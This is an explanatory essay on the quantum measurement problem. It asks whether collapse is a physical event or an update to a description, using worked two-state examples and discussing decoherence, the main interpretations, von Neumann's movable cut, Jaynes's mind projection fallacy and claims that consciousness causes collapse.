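# Is Quantum Collapse a Physical Event or a Change of Description? The Measurement Problem and Claims about Consciousness

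## The two rules of quantum mechanics and why they conflict

Quantum mechanics is the theory of atoms, electrons, light and the things they make up. Physicists use it to calculate how likely each possible result of an experiment is, and its predictions have held up for a century. The textbook version has two rules for how the description of a system changes over time. Under the first rule, the description changes smoothly, with no randomness. The second rule, collapse, applies when physicists measure something, and it changes the description suddenly and at random. The measurement problem is the difficulty of reconciling these rules.

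Hardly anyone disputes the methods for calculating probabilities in quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory* explains that the disagreement is over what, if anything, to add to them. Some hold that collapse is an event in nature, while others hold that it is a correction people make to their own description once they know a result. The answer also bears on the popular idea that conscious observers help bring about physical results by looking.

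### One system, two rules

The simplest quantum system has two distinguishable conditions. In the Stern–Gerlach experiment, for instance, a beam of silver atoms passes through an uneven magnetic field and splits into separate beams instead of smearing out. Take a system with two such results and label them 0 and 1. Its quantum state, also called the wave function and written ψ, is the mathematical object from which the theory yields the probability of each result. Here is a state that will serve as an example throughout:

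ψ = 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩

The symbol |0⟩ stands for the state in which a measurement is certain to give 0, and |1⟩ for the state in which it is certain to give 1. A weighted sum of the two, such as 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, is a superposition. Under the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born, the probability of a result is the squared size of its weight. In this example, result 0 has probability 0.6² = 0.36 and result 1 has probability 0.8² = 0.64. Nobody can predict the result of a single run, but a thousand runs with the same state will give roughly 360 zeros and 640 ones.

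It is tempting to think that each system is really in state |0⟩ or state |1⟩ and that the weights only express ignorance of which. A different measurement on the same system shows why that won't do. Let its two results be a and b, with these states:

|a⟩ = 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩  and  |b⟩ = 0.8 |0⟩ − 0.6 |1⟩

The example state is |a⟩, so this measurement gives a every time. Now take a batch in which 36 per cent of the systems are in |0⟩ and 64 per cent are in |1⟩. A system in |0⟩ gives a with probability 0.36, and a system in |1⟩ gives a with probability 0.64. Over the whole batch, the probability of a is 0.36 × 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.54. The batch therefore gives the same statistics as the superposition when we measure 0 or 1, but very different statistics when we measure a or b. Physicists call effects of this kind interference, and the best-known example is the striped pattern that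 particles build up behind two slits.

The example also shows that whether a state is a superposition depends on the measurement. The same state is a superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩ for one measurement and just |a⟩ for the other.

As long as nobody measures the system, its state changes by the Schrödinger equation:

iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

Here H represents the system's energy, ħ is a constant of nature and i is the square root of −1. Physicists call this change unitary evolution. It is deterministic, since the state now fixes the state at every later time, and it is reversible. It is also linear, which causes the conflict between the two rules. If the equation takes |0⟩ to some state X and |1⟩ to some state Y, then it takes 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ to 0.6 X + 0.8 Y. The weights stay the same however complicated X and Y are.

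The second rule is collapse. If the measurement gives 1, the physicist replaces 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ with |1⟩. In the 1935 edition of his textbook, Paul Dirac justified this step by arguing that a second measurement made immediately after the first must give the same result, so the state after the first must be one in which that result is certain. Unlike in unitary evolution, the state before the measurement does not determine the state after it, and nobody can recover the weights 0.6 and 0.8 from |1⟩.

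A theory can contain two incompatible rules without being inconsistent if they apply in different situations. Muller (2023), in *Six Measurement Problems of Quantum Mechanics*, points out that the standard theory narrowly avoids contradiction by applying the Schrödinger equation only when nobody is measuring the system. Its consistency therefore depends on what counts as "measuring", which the theory does not define. The philosopher Maudlin (1995), in *Three Measurement Problems*, thought this little better than a law that holds except when it is cloudy, without specifying what kind of clouds or how many. Working physicists use a rule of thumb that John Bell described. When in doubt, they treat more of the set-up as quantum, until including more makes no practical difference. This works very well, but it leaves open what physically happens when a measurement ends.

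### What happens when the device is quantum too

A measuring device consists of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation ought to apply to it as well. Let the device start in a state |ready⟩ and have two further states, |reads 0⟩ and |reads 1⟩. A device that works must get the easy cases right:

|0⟩ |ready⟩ → |0⟩ |reads 0⟩

|1⟩ |ready⟩ → |1⟩ |reads 1⟩

These two lines, together with linearity, settle what happens to the example state:

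(0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩) |ready⟩ → 0.6 |0⟩ |reads 0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |reads 1⟩

The right-hand side is a superposition of two device readings, each paired with the matching state of the system. The system and the device are now entangled, meaning that neither has a definite state of its own. Unitary evolution leaves this same superposition in every run, whereas collapse would have left |0⟩ |reads 0⟩ in 36 per cent of runs and |1⟩ |reads 1⟩ in 64 per cent.

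Real measurements often disturb what they measure, but Muller shows that the sum still contains both readings whatever condition the device leaves the system in. If a person looks at the device, that only adds another factor to each term, so the sum then contains an observer who has seen 0 and an observer who has seen 1. Somewhere along this chain from system to observer, the calculation has to stop using unitary evolution and apply collapse. Physicists call that place the cut. John von Neumann, the mathematician who gave the theory its rigorous form in 1932, held that the cut's position is to some extent arbitrary.

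A more promising repair appeals to the device's microscopic state. Nobody controls the exact arrangement of the atoms in a pointer, and perhaps small differences in it make the result 0 in one run and 1 in the next. Von Neumann considered this and rejected it. In Muller's version of the argument, the share of runs that end in each reading depends only on the spread of starting conditions in the device, not on the weights 0.6 and 0.8. To give 36 and 64 per cent for this system and 50 and 50 for another, the device would need a different spread for each, matched to the system before the two interacted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Quantum Theory* reports a more general proof, by Angelo Bassi and GianCarlo Ghirardi in 2000, that superpositions of visibly different device states are unavoidable with the Schrödinger equation alone.

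### Three claims that cannot all hold

Maudlin put the problem as a conflict between three claims. Slightly reworded, they are these:

- The quantum state is complete: every physical fact about a system is reflected in its state.
- The quantum state always evolves unitarily.
- Measurements have single results: at the end the device reads 0 and not 1, or 1 and not 0.

If the quantum state always evolves unitarily, the measurement ends in the sum above. If that state is also a complete description, the sum contains everything there is to know about the device, but it does not single out one reading.

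The argument has a gap, which Maudlin acknowledged. His first version gave both readings equal weight, and a state that treats them alike can hardly represent just one of them. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 break that symmetry, so someone could say that the device always shows the reading with the larger weight. The example state would then give 1 in every run, but the Born rule predicts 0 in 36 per cent of runs, and laboratory results agree. Two runs can therefore begin in exactly the same state and end with different readings. If the state evolves deterministically, both runs also end in the same state, so the difference between the readings is a physical fact that the state leaves out.

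Muller closes the gap another way, by assuming that a quantity has a definite value exactly when the state makes that value certain. Most presentations leave this premise unstated. The sum makes neither reading certain as long as neither weight is zero, so by this premise the device has no definite reading. Muller also thinks that Maudlin's argument from statistics is a problem only for determinists, because if a state fixes only the probabilities of results, we should expect the same state to give different results. This is a fair reply about the moment of measurement, but it helps less afterwards, when the device shows 1 and the uncollapsed state still contains both readings.

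Maudlin distinguishes between a description being complete and being real. In classical electromagnetism, physicists can describe the electric and magnetic fields with mathematical quantities called potentials. The potentials are complete because two systems with the same potentials have the same fields. But they are not real in the sense that the fields are, because many different potentials describe the same field. A quantum state could likewise contain every physical fact and still include features that belong only to the description.

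Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to give up at least one claim, and each choice costs something.

Pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, gives up completeness. Particles always have definite positions, the quantum state guides their motion, and those positions determine what the device reads. But each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at that instant, however distant, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. A more modest way to give up completeness is to treat the quantum state as a description only of large collections of systems. Maudlin replies that individual devices do point one way or the other, so a complete physics should represent that fact.

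In collapse theories, the best known of which is GRW (named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber), quantum states do not always evolve unitarily. These theories add a random physical process to the Schrödinger equation, along with new constants of nature that are not derived from any deeper principle.

Many-worlds theories, which descend from Hugh Everett's 1957 thesis, deny that a measurement has a single result. Both terms of the sum are equally real, and each contains an observer who sees one reading. Maudlin objects that the Born rule then loses its meaning, because if both results are sure to happen, it is unclear what has a probability of 0.64. David Deutsch and David Wallace answer that a rational person in a branching world should count each branch in proportion to its squared weight when making decisions. McKeever and Nazir (2026), in *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations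 of Quantum Mechanics*, describe this as one influential proposal in an ongoing debate.

### What decoherence explains

It may seem that physics has already dealt with all this, since nobody ever sees a pointer interfere with itself. The explanation for that is decoherence, the loss of observable interference when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. To follow it one needs the density matrix, a table of numbers that gives all the predictions for a system even when the system has no state of its own or when nobody knows the state fully. For the example state the table has two rows and two columns:

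first row: 0.36, 0.48

second row: 0.48, 0.64

The numbers on the diagonal, 0.36 and 0.64, are the probabilities of 0 and 1. The two off-diagonal entries, both 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, represent interference. With them, the example state gives the result a with certainty; without them, the probability of a would be 54 per cent.

When something in the surroundings, such as a photon, bounces off the system, it can leave in a slightly different state depending on whether the system is in |0⟩ or |1⟩. The off-diagonal entries then shrink by a factor that measures how alike the photon's two possible states are. If that factor is 0.9, one photon cuts the entries from 0.48 to about 0.43, and fifty such photons cut them to about 0.002. The diagonal entries don't change. Air molecules and light constantly strike any object of everyday size, so its interference vanishes almost at once. This happens even if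 none of those particles reaches a person's eye or a laboratory instrument.

The table compares the density matrix at each stage, with the chance of getting a in the "a or b?" measurement.

| Stage | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Off-diagonal entries | Chance of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any interaction | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1 |
| After decoherence | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.54 |
| After collapse to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
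| After collapse to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |

Decoherence takes the system from the first row to the second, where its density matrix is identical to that of the mixed batch, 36 per cent |0⟩ and 64 per cent |1⟩, so no measurement on the system alone can tell the two apart. According to McKeever and Nazir, decoherence also determines which device states are stable enough to serve as readings and spreads copies of the reading through the surroundings, so that different observers can find the same one.

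Decoherence does not take the system from the second row of the table to either of the last two, so both possibilities remain. Maudlin argues that we can be ignorant of whether the system is in |0⟩ or |1⟩ only if there is a fact about which state it is in. In the batch there is such a fact, because each system has its own state and somebody could look up the record. After decoherence, however, the full state of system and surroundings is still a single superposition with weights 0.6 and 0.8. If that state is complete, there is no further fact about which result occurred. Physicists call the batch a proper mixture and the decohered system an improper one. *Quantum Decoherence* (2019) also concludes that decoherence cannot by itself solve the measurement problem, but adds that whether one sees a genuine difficulty here at all depends strongly on how one interprets quantum states.

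### Two questions, not one

That last remark points to a common confusion in the debate. People often treat whether the quantum state is a physical thing and whether collapse is a physical event as one question. They have some reason to, because if the state is only someone's knowledge or belief, then collapse is only a revision of it. This is the bookkeeping reading, on which collapse is a change in a description and not an additional physical process. Dirac instead wrote that a measurement causes the system to jump. This is the physical-collapse reading, on which collapse happens in nature whether or not anyone describes it.

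But the answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. In many-worlds and pilot-wave theories, the quantum state is typically part of the physical world, and it never collapses. Someone who has seen the device read 1 drops the other term from the calculation because it no longer matters for what they will see next, but that term is still part of the quantum state.

| Position | Is the quantum state a physical thing? | Is collapse a physical event? |
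|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | Yes | Yes, a random process that needs no observer |
| Many-worlds | Yes | No, every result occurs on some branch |
| Pilot-wave theory | Yes, though some treat it as more like a law | No, particle positions settle the result |
| QBism | No, it expresses one person's beliefs | No, the person revises those beliefs |
| Relational quantum mechanics | Not a basic one | No, results hold relative to another system |
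| Consciousness causes collapse | Yes | Yes, when a conscious observer becomes aware of the result |

QBism, which grew out of "quantum Bayesianism", most thoroughly rejects the idea that a quantum state describes a physical system. *QBism, Polishing Some Points* (2025) describes probability as "a personal accounting of what one expects". QBists extend this to quantum states, so two people may rightly assign different states to the same system. On this view the three claims do not conflict, because the state never described the device. The sudden change in the state after a measurement then represents no physical discontinuity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory* explains. Relational quantum mechanics treats results as physical but relative, so a quantity can have a value for one system and none for another that has not interacted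 with it.

The view in the last row, which the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed in 1961, places collapse at the moment an observer learns the result, as the new-knowledge view does, but treats it as a physical event, as the jump view does. No mainstream approach gives conscious observers a special physical role, and the technical word "observable" means only a quantity that one can measure. On the bookkeeping reading, an observer's awareness coincides with collapse only because learning a result prompts the observer to revise the description, so the coincidence is no evidence that awareness acts on the system.

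An experiment could in principle distinguish between the answers in the second column. If the device and the system evolve unitarily, the 0.48 entries vanish from the system's own density matrix but remain in the density matrix of the two together. A joint version of the "a or b?" measurement, on system and device at once, would give "a" every time. If a physical collapse had taken place, it would give "a" in only about 54 per cent of runs. Nobody can make this measurement on a device of ordinary size, with all its atoms and the air around it. It also would not decide between the table's four positions without physical collapse, since all of them are meant to reproduce the same quantum probabilities.

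## How to tell a convention from a physical fact

Many parts of physical theories belong to the description rather than to the thing described. Longitude starts at Greenwich because an international conference chose that line in 1884, and the coastlines would be in the same places if it had chosen Paris. Other cases are less obvious, and some took physicists decades to sort out. Three of these, none involving quantum mechanics, suggest what evidence would help decide whether collapse is a physical event.

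### An infinity, a clock setting and a ball in a box

In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of Einstein's equations of gravity for the space and time around a spherical mass. In the coordinates that physicists usually use for it, one term is

1 / (1 − R/r)

Here r is the distance from the centre, and R is a length proportional to the mass, about three kilometres for the Sun. If all the mass lies within R, the object is a black hole and R marks its horizon. The term becomes infinite there because of the choice of coordinates, although for years many physicists suspected a physical cause. Georges Lemaître showed in 1933 that in other coordinates every term stays finite at the horizon. Longitude fails in a similar way at the North Pole. All the meridians meet there, so the pole has no single longitude, but the ice at the pole is physically no different from the ice around it.

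Another check is to calculate a quantity that is the same in all coordinates, such as 12R²/r⁶, which measures how strongly space and time curve. At the horizon it equals 12/R⁴, which is finite. At the centre it is infinite, so no change of coordinates can remove the infinity there. Physicists had been wrong about the infinity at the horizon but right that the horizon is physically special, since nothing that falls through it can send a signal back out.

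Philosophers still argue about the second case, whether two distant events happen at the same time. Suppose a flash of light leaves clock A at 0 seconds, reflects off a mirror at B, and returns to A at 10 seconds. Einstein's 1905 answer was that it reached B at 5 seconds, which assumes that light travels equally fast both ways. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that we could choose any time between 0 and 10. If we choose 3 seconds, the light took 3 seconds to get there and 7 to get back.

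The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity* explains why this choice is hard to refute by experiment. Measuring the speed of light in one direction requires synchronised clocks at both ends, and how to synchronise them is the question at issue. One proposal was to let an explosion halfway between A and B drive two equal masses apart, so that they must reach A and B simultaneously. But conservation of momentum, in its usual form, already relies on one-way speeds. The general reply to such schemes is to describe the same procedure with the clocks set differently. This changes the form of familiar laws, but every observable event stays the same. John Winnie rewrote the whole of special relativity this way in 1970.

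David Malament objected in 1977 that Einstein's choice is special. He proved that it is the only simultaneity relation that meets a few natural conditions and can be defined from one steadily moving observer and the facts about which events could influence which. Critics question the conditions. Sahotra Sarkar and John Stachel, for instance, saw no physical reason to require that the relation stay the same when past and future are swapped, and without that requirement other relations qualify. Malament's theorem gives a reason to prefer 5 seconds, but it doesn't supply an experiment that would come out differently if we chose 3. All sides accept that the choice has physical limits, because the light can't reach B before it leaves A or after it gets back.

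The third case is closer to collapse. A ball rolls about in a closed box, and we know only that it is somewhere inside. Our probability density spreads the chance of finding it evenly along the box. Then someone looks and sees the ball in the left half. The density doubles on the left and drops to zero on the right, although the ball has done nothing unusual. Givental (2026), in *Intelligent Qubits*, points out that this classical density "collapses" whenever a measurement brings new information, and that we could ask the same questions about it as about quantum collapse. *Einstein's 1935 Letters to Schrödinger and Popper* (2025) describes a family of models in which a quantum system is also in a definite physical condition all along, and collapse is an update to incomplete knowledge of it.

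Givental also gives a reason for caution. In classical physics, we can keep measuring and narrow the density towards a single point, so we can safely assume that the ball has a definite position and speed whether or not anyone knows them. In quantum mechanics, a later measurement can destroy the information we gained from an earlier one.

### Three questions to ask of any item in a theory

The examples suggest three questions:

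- Could we assign the item differently and leave every prediction unchanged?
- Does the item change when only someone's information changes?
- Does the change leave an effect that a person without that information could detect?

The time at B is a convention by the first of these, because we can choose 3 seconds or 5 and predict the same events. We can't choose the ball's density freely in this way. Someone who knows only that the ball is in the box, and who bets as if it were on the left nine times out of ten, will lose money. So an item can affect predictions and still describe information.

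The second question is harder to apply than it seems, because looking at something usually also affects it. A camera can separate the two. If it records the ball's position and someone reads the recording an hour later, the reading changes the probability density for the moment of the recording but doesn't affect the ball.

We can apply the third question to a thousand such boxes, opened by a colleague who hasn't seen the recordings. The colleague finds about 500 balls on the left, whether or not someone else has read the recordings. If reading them pushed balls to the left, the colleague would find too many there.

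Unchanged statistics do not prove that nothing physical changed. Suppose a machine moves every ball to the opposite half of its box. The colleague still finds about 500 on the left, although every ball has moved. So when a person without the information detects no difference, those statistics provide no evidence of a change, but one may still have occurred.

### Relative to an observer, but not dependent on a mind

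Velocity is easy to mistake for a convention because we can choose the frame of reference, meaning what we measure motion against. But once we have chosen a frame, we can't choose the velocity. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30. Someone in a seat says the passenger is moving at 1 metre per second, someone on the platform says 31, and either can do all the physics correctly. If the passenger walks into the carriage door, both calculate the same force for the bump, because it depends on the passenger's speed relative to the door.

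An "observer" in relativity is just a state of motion with clocks and rulers attached, so a stone can serve as one. A quantity is observer-relative if its value depends on which system we measure it against, and mind-dependent if its value depends on what somebody knows, believes or experiences. Velocity is observer-relative but not mind-dependent. According to relational quantum mechanics, measurement results are observer-relative in much the same sense, and an atom can serve as the observer.

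The density of the ball in the box is mind-dependent, at least if we count anything that holds information as a mind. A robot with a camera would do, and it need not be conscious. But the density is only a description of the ball, so the mind has no power over the ball.

### A convention with something physical in it

Maudlin used the electromagnetic potentials to show that a description can be complete without being real in every detail. These potentials are only partly conventional. Physicists can add the slope of any smooth function to the magnetic potential without changing the magnetic field, which for a long time made the potential look like just a calculating tool.

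In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm worked out what should happen to electrons that pass on either side of a long, thin magnetic coil. The field stays inside the coil, so the electrons travel only where it is zero. Quantum mechanics nevertheless predicts that their striped interference pattern will shift when the current in the coil changes. The two routes differ in phase, which measures how far the crests of one wave are out of step with those of the other, and the coil adds

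phase shift = eΦ/ħ

where e is the electron's charge and Φ is the magnetic flux, the total amount of field passing through the coil. Akira Tonomura and colleagues confirmed the effect in 1986, using a ring-shaped magnet inside a superconducting shield that kept the field away from the electrons.

The flux Φ equals the sum of the potential along a closed loop around the coil. Adding the slope of a smooth function changes the potential at each point but not this sum, because the slope's rises and falls cancel around the loop, as they do for a hiker who returns to the starting point. So the potential's value at any one point is a convention, but the total around the loop has measurable consequences. Physicists still disagree about whether the potential acts on the electrons where they are or the field acts on them from a distance.

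A quantum state also combines convention and physical fact. Multiplying the example state by −1 changes no predictions, so the overall sign is a convention. Reversing the sign of only one weight gives 0.6 |0⟩ − 0.8 |1⟩. The chances of 0 and 1 are still 0.36 and 0.64, but the chance of getting a in the "a or b?" measurement falls from 1 to (0.36 − 0.64)², or about 0.08. Because the relative sign affects predictions and the overall sign doesn't, anyone who argues that the quantum state is "just a convention" or "just real" has to specify which part of it they mean.

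### Jaynes and the mind projection fallacy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes long argued that probabilities represent incomplete information, not properties of things. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), he called the opposite view the "mind projection fallacy". *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) describes two forms of the fallacy, mistaking something imagined for a real property of nature and mistaking one's own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. Jaynes thought that the standard reading of quantum mechanics makes the second mistake when it says that whatever the quantum state leaves open is also undetermined in nature. He argued that no experiment could show that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one. Many deterministic computer programs, for instance, could produce clicks with the same long-run frequencies as random clicks.

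His favourite illustration was an urn holding ten balls, four of them red. Suppose we draw two without looking or putting either back. The chance that the first is red is 4 in 10. If we then learn that the second was red, the chance that the first was red drops to 3 in 9. The second draw can't have affected the first, so only our information about the first has changed. If we learn instead that the first was red, the chance that the second was red also drops to 3 in 9, but here the first draw did change what was in the urn. The probabilities are equal though only one reflects a physical influence, so we can't tell from a probability alone whether one draw influenced the other.

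In 1964, John Bell proved that theories of a certain local kind cannot reproduce the quantum correlations between distant particles. Jaynes used the urn example to argue that Bell had mistaken a logical connection between distant results for a physical one. *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem* (2004) replies that Bell's formula was about physics from the start, because one can derive it from a model of the particles with local processes and random starting conditions. That seems right, and Jaynes's own distinction supports the reply. The urn analogy shows that a correlation need not involve an influence, but it doesn't show that a local physical model can produce these particular correlations.

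His broader complaint has held up better. In *Probability in Quantum Theory* (1990), he wrote that quantum theory mixes realities of nature with incomplete human information, "all scrambled up by Heisenberg and Bohr into an omelette". He wanted to separate the two, so that physical laws would describe causes and probability theory would describe inferences. *Unscrambling the omelette of causation and inference* (2020) takes up this task with a mathematical framework that formally separates influence from inference.

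Jaynes thought it wasn't enough to relabel quantum probabilities as ignorance, because that would leave out the relative phases of an atom's energy states. These phases can determine the polarisation of the light the atom emits, and experimenters can measure that polarisation. So he conceded that "there has to be something physically real" in the phases. He hoped a future theory would describe our ignorance in terms of deeper variables that include the phases, but admitted he couldn't say what those variables were.

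### Can probability be in the mind if the quantum state is not?

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the fallacy Jaynes described to a wider audience through essays that are now on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. In *Probability is in the Mind* he imagines a coin that we know to be biased, though we don't know which way. Before seeing the result, we should still give heads a probability of 0.5, even though the coin won't land heads half the time in the long run. A robot that watches the toss closely might predict the result with 90 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "real probability", only different states of partial information.

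He treats the quantum state differently. His series on quantum physics began in April 2008 with a post that, according to the summary reposted by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Quantum Explanations*, takes "a strictly realist perspective". In *Configurations and Amplitude* he calls the amplitudes, which are the weights in a quantum state, "a fact within the territory", meaning that they belong to the world and not to anyone's map of it. A reader soon asked why this wasn't a case of mind projection. The question came up again in 2025 on LessWrong. *Why abandon "probability is in the mind"* argues that nobody thinks rain is fundamentally random because we can't predict where each drop will fall, and asks why quantum events should be an exception.

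People can have beliefs about things other than their own beliefs. "The coin landed heads" expresses somebody's belief, but it is about the coin, and it is true or false whatever anyone knows. "The quantum state is real" is the same kind of claim. Someone who makes it may be wrong, but they aren't confusing knowledge with the world just because they are expressing a belief.

The more substantial reply, which commenters in the thread also gave, is that amplitudes aren't probabilities. In Yudkowsky's example, a photon can take two paths through a set of mirrors to reach one of two detectors. With both paths open, the amplitudes for reaching detector 1 cancel, and it never fires. If someone blocks either path, a quarter of the photons reach detector 1. Opening the second path therefore makes detection at detector 1 less likely, which ignorance of the photon's path can't explain.

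*Distinct Configurations* adds a small sensor to one path, and the sensor's state changes if the photon passes. Because of this decoherence, the amplitudes no longer cancel, and each detector fires half the time, even if nobody knows the sensor is there. Someone watching only the detectors could notice the difference, so by the third question the sensor's effect is physical. The effect doesn't require a mind, but like all decoherence, it doesn't determine which detector fires.

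*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) likewise holds that interference rules out reading the quantum state as ignorance of an ordinary position and momentum. But interference alone may not rule out every version of that idea. *The Category Mistake of Cislunar Time* (2026) describes a toy model that Robert Spekkens designed in 2007, which is classical except that an observer can know at most half of what there is to know about a system. The simplest system has four possible conditions, and an observer can only narrow them to two. The model reproduces a form of interference, although its states only describe knowledge. It can't reproduce the correlations in Bell's theorem, so it can't replace quantum mechanics, but it weakens the inference that amplitudes are physical things because they cancel.

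Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but it depends on his preference for many-worlds. If every result occurs, nothing about the future is random, and a probability of 0.64 can express a person's uncertainty about which branch they are on. Someone who believes that each measurement has a single result would instead have to say either that something unknown decides the result, as Jaynes suspected, or that some probabilities are in the world.

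## What the formalism shows about where collapse happens

If collapse is an event in nature, it should happen at some place and time. The mathematics of quantum mechanics gives the probabilities of results but largely leaves open where collapse happens. John von Neumann showed this in *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, first published in German in 1932.

Von Neumann's example is a temperature reading. We can simply say that the observer reads the thermometer. We can also count the thermometer as part of the observed system, calculate how the mercury expands, and say that the observer sees the length of the column. We could then follow the light from the column to the retina and, with enough physiology, the signal into the brain. However far we calculate, at some point we have to stop and say that the observer perceives the result. Von Neumann saw that he had to prove we are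 free to choose where to put this cut between the observed system and the observer, because moving it might have changed the predictions.

### Moving the cut along a chain

A device measures the example state, 0.6 |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩, and an eye looks at the device. If the cut lies between the system and the device, the system collapses to |0⟩ in 36 per cent of runs and to |1⟩ in 64 per cent, and the device and the eye copy the result.

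If the cut lies between the device and the eye, the system and the device first evolve unitarily into

0.6 |0⟩ |reads 0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |reads 1⟩

When the eye looks, only one term survives, with the same probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. If the cut lies beyond the eye, the sum grows by one more factor before it collapses:

0.6 |0⟩ |reads 0⟩ |sees 0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |reads 1⟩ |sees 1⟩

In all three calculations the eye records 0 in 36 per cent of runs. Von Neumann proved in general that the different cuts also give the same predictions for anything we later measure on the system alone. Their predictions can differ for joint measurements on several links of the chain at once. The last two columns of this table give the chance of "a" in a joint version of the "a or b?" measurement.

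| Position of the cut | Eye records 0 | System alone gives a | System and device together, before the eye looks | System, device and eye together, after it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between system and device | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Between device and eye | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Beyond the eye | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |

So we can move the cut further from the system without changing any prediction, as long as nobody measures interference of everything below the new cut as a whole. Such a measurement has to include every part that carries a trace of the result. Leaving out even one, such as a photon that bounced off the pointer, removes the interference and brings the chance back to 0.54. Some thought experiments imagine a superobserver who can make this measurement even on an ordinary device.

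The cut also has a lower limit. *Schrödinger's Cat -- Amended* points out that it has to stay above anything that shows interference, which now includes whole atoms passing through a double slit.

The formalism also doesn't fix the time of collapse. *Quantum Zeno effect by general measurements* describes a chain in which a second device, or a person, reads the first device's pointer some time after it registers a result. The final state of the system and the first device is the same however long the delay, so we can say the measurement ended either when the pointer moved or when it was read.

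Physicists have interpreted this freedom differently. According to *The role of the observer in the Everett interpretation* (2012), Heisenberg thought it fundamental, while Bohr preferred to place the cut somewhere inside the measuring apparatus. *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments* (2021) distinguishes an objective cut, which is the same for everyone, from a subjective one, which each person may place anywhere as long as they stay on the observing side of it. The subjective cut suits the bookkeeping reading, since it lets two people describe the same measurement differently.

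Laudisa (2025), in *Between Myth and History*, argues that von Neumann's result is in tension with the idea that collapse is a physical process. If something real collapses during a measurement, it is hard to see how we could be free to choose where it happens. But von Neumann's proof shows only that the usual measurements can't reveal where it happens. In the clock example, no experiment could show whether the light reached B at 3 seconds or at 5, but for collapse the table's last two columns give different numbers, so a physical collapse could have a definite location that nobody has yet been able to detect.

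### What changes when nobody reads the result

The word "collapse" covers two changes. In the first, the unread update, a device measures the example system and nobody looks at the result, and the off-diagonal entries of the system's density matrix go from 0.48 to 0. In the second, the read update, somebody then learns the result, and the diagonal entries go from 0.36 and 0.64 to 1 and 0, or to 0 and 1. Von Neumann's formula for measurement gives a mixture of all the possible results with their probabilities, so it describes the unread update but not the further step of picking out one result.

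A test for the equal superposition, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, shows the unread update clearly. The example state passes it with probability

(0.6 + 0.8)² / 2 = 0.98

For any density matrix with real entries, the chance of passing is 0.5 plus the off-diagonal entry. After the measurement, that entry is 0, so the chance is 0.5. If a colleague runs this test on a thousand systems, about 980 will pass when no device has measured them, and about 500 when one has. This is true even if the colleague doesn't know there was a device and nobody ever reads it, so by the third question from the previous section, the unread update involves a physical change.

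The interaction between system and device already produces this change, as photons do in decoherence, so no collapse process is needed. If a crude device only halves the off-diagonal entry, to 0.24, the chance of passing falls to 0.74. A device whose two readings are perfectly distinct lowers that chance to 0.5. The change is therefore as gradual as the interaction. *Quantum measurements with, and yet without an Observer* (2020) likewise finds that probes nobody examines affect the predictions only by destroying interference.

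The read update is different. Somebody who reads 1 should now expect the result a with probability 0.64 instead of 0.54, and somebody who reads 0 should expect it with probability 0.36. A colleague who doesn't know what was read still finds a in 54 per cent of runs, and the reading doesn't change the statistics of any other measurement the colleague could make. With the record in hand, the colleague can sort the runs and will find a in 36 per cent of those marked 0 and 64 per cent of those marked 1. Anyone who ignores the record will therefore make worse predictions. But the statistics would be the same whether a physical collapse had made the two groups different or the sorting had only picked out a difference that was already there.

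In *Measurement in Quantum Field Theory*, Fewster and Verch (2023) calculate both kinds of update for quantum fields, which they call "non-selective" and "selective". They model the interaction between a field and the probe that measures it as an ordinary physical process. Updating the field's state afterwards is then, in their words, "an exercise in book-keeping", a way to organize the calculation of probabilities given what we have learned. This method doesn't solve the whole measurement problem, nor do they aim to. Ordinary bookkeeping records a fact that already held, as when we look at the ball in the box, but unitary evolution leaves the probe in a superposition of readings, so something else has to account for the reading we find.

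### Two particles far apart

With two distant particles, the device that measures one of them never touches the other. Let a source send one particle to a laboratory on the left and another to a laboratory on the right, in the entangled state

0.6 |0⟩ |0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩ |1⟩

If the left laboratory measures its particle and gets 1, the collapse rule puts the right particle in |1⟩ at once, however far away it is. But if nobody on the right hears about the measurement, the right particle's density matrix stays the same, even though collapse appears to involve an influence travelling faster than light. Before the measurement, the matrix has probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64 and off-diagonal entries of 0. Afterwards, the right particle is in |0⟩ in 36 per cent of runs and in |1⟩ in the rest, which gives the same entries.

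Perhaps the left laboratory could send a message by choosing a different measurement. Suppose it measures "a or b?" instead. It gets a in about 54 per cent of runs, after which the right particle gives 0 with probability 0.24. In the other 46 per cent it gets b, and the right particle gives 0 with probability 0.5. Over all runs, the right laboratory finds 0 with probability

0.54 × 0.24 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.36

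as before. The off-diagonal entries also average to 0, so no other measurement on the right would reveal the choice. This is an instance of no-signalling, which says that measuring one of two separated systems changes no statistics at the other. The reason is that the left device interacts only with the left particle, and unitary evolution on the left alone can't alter the right particle's density matrix. People on the right can see the correlation only after they receive the results from the left, and those results travel no faster than light.

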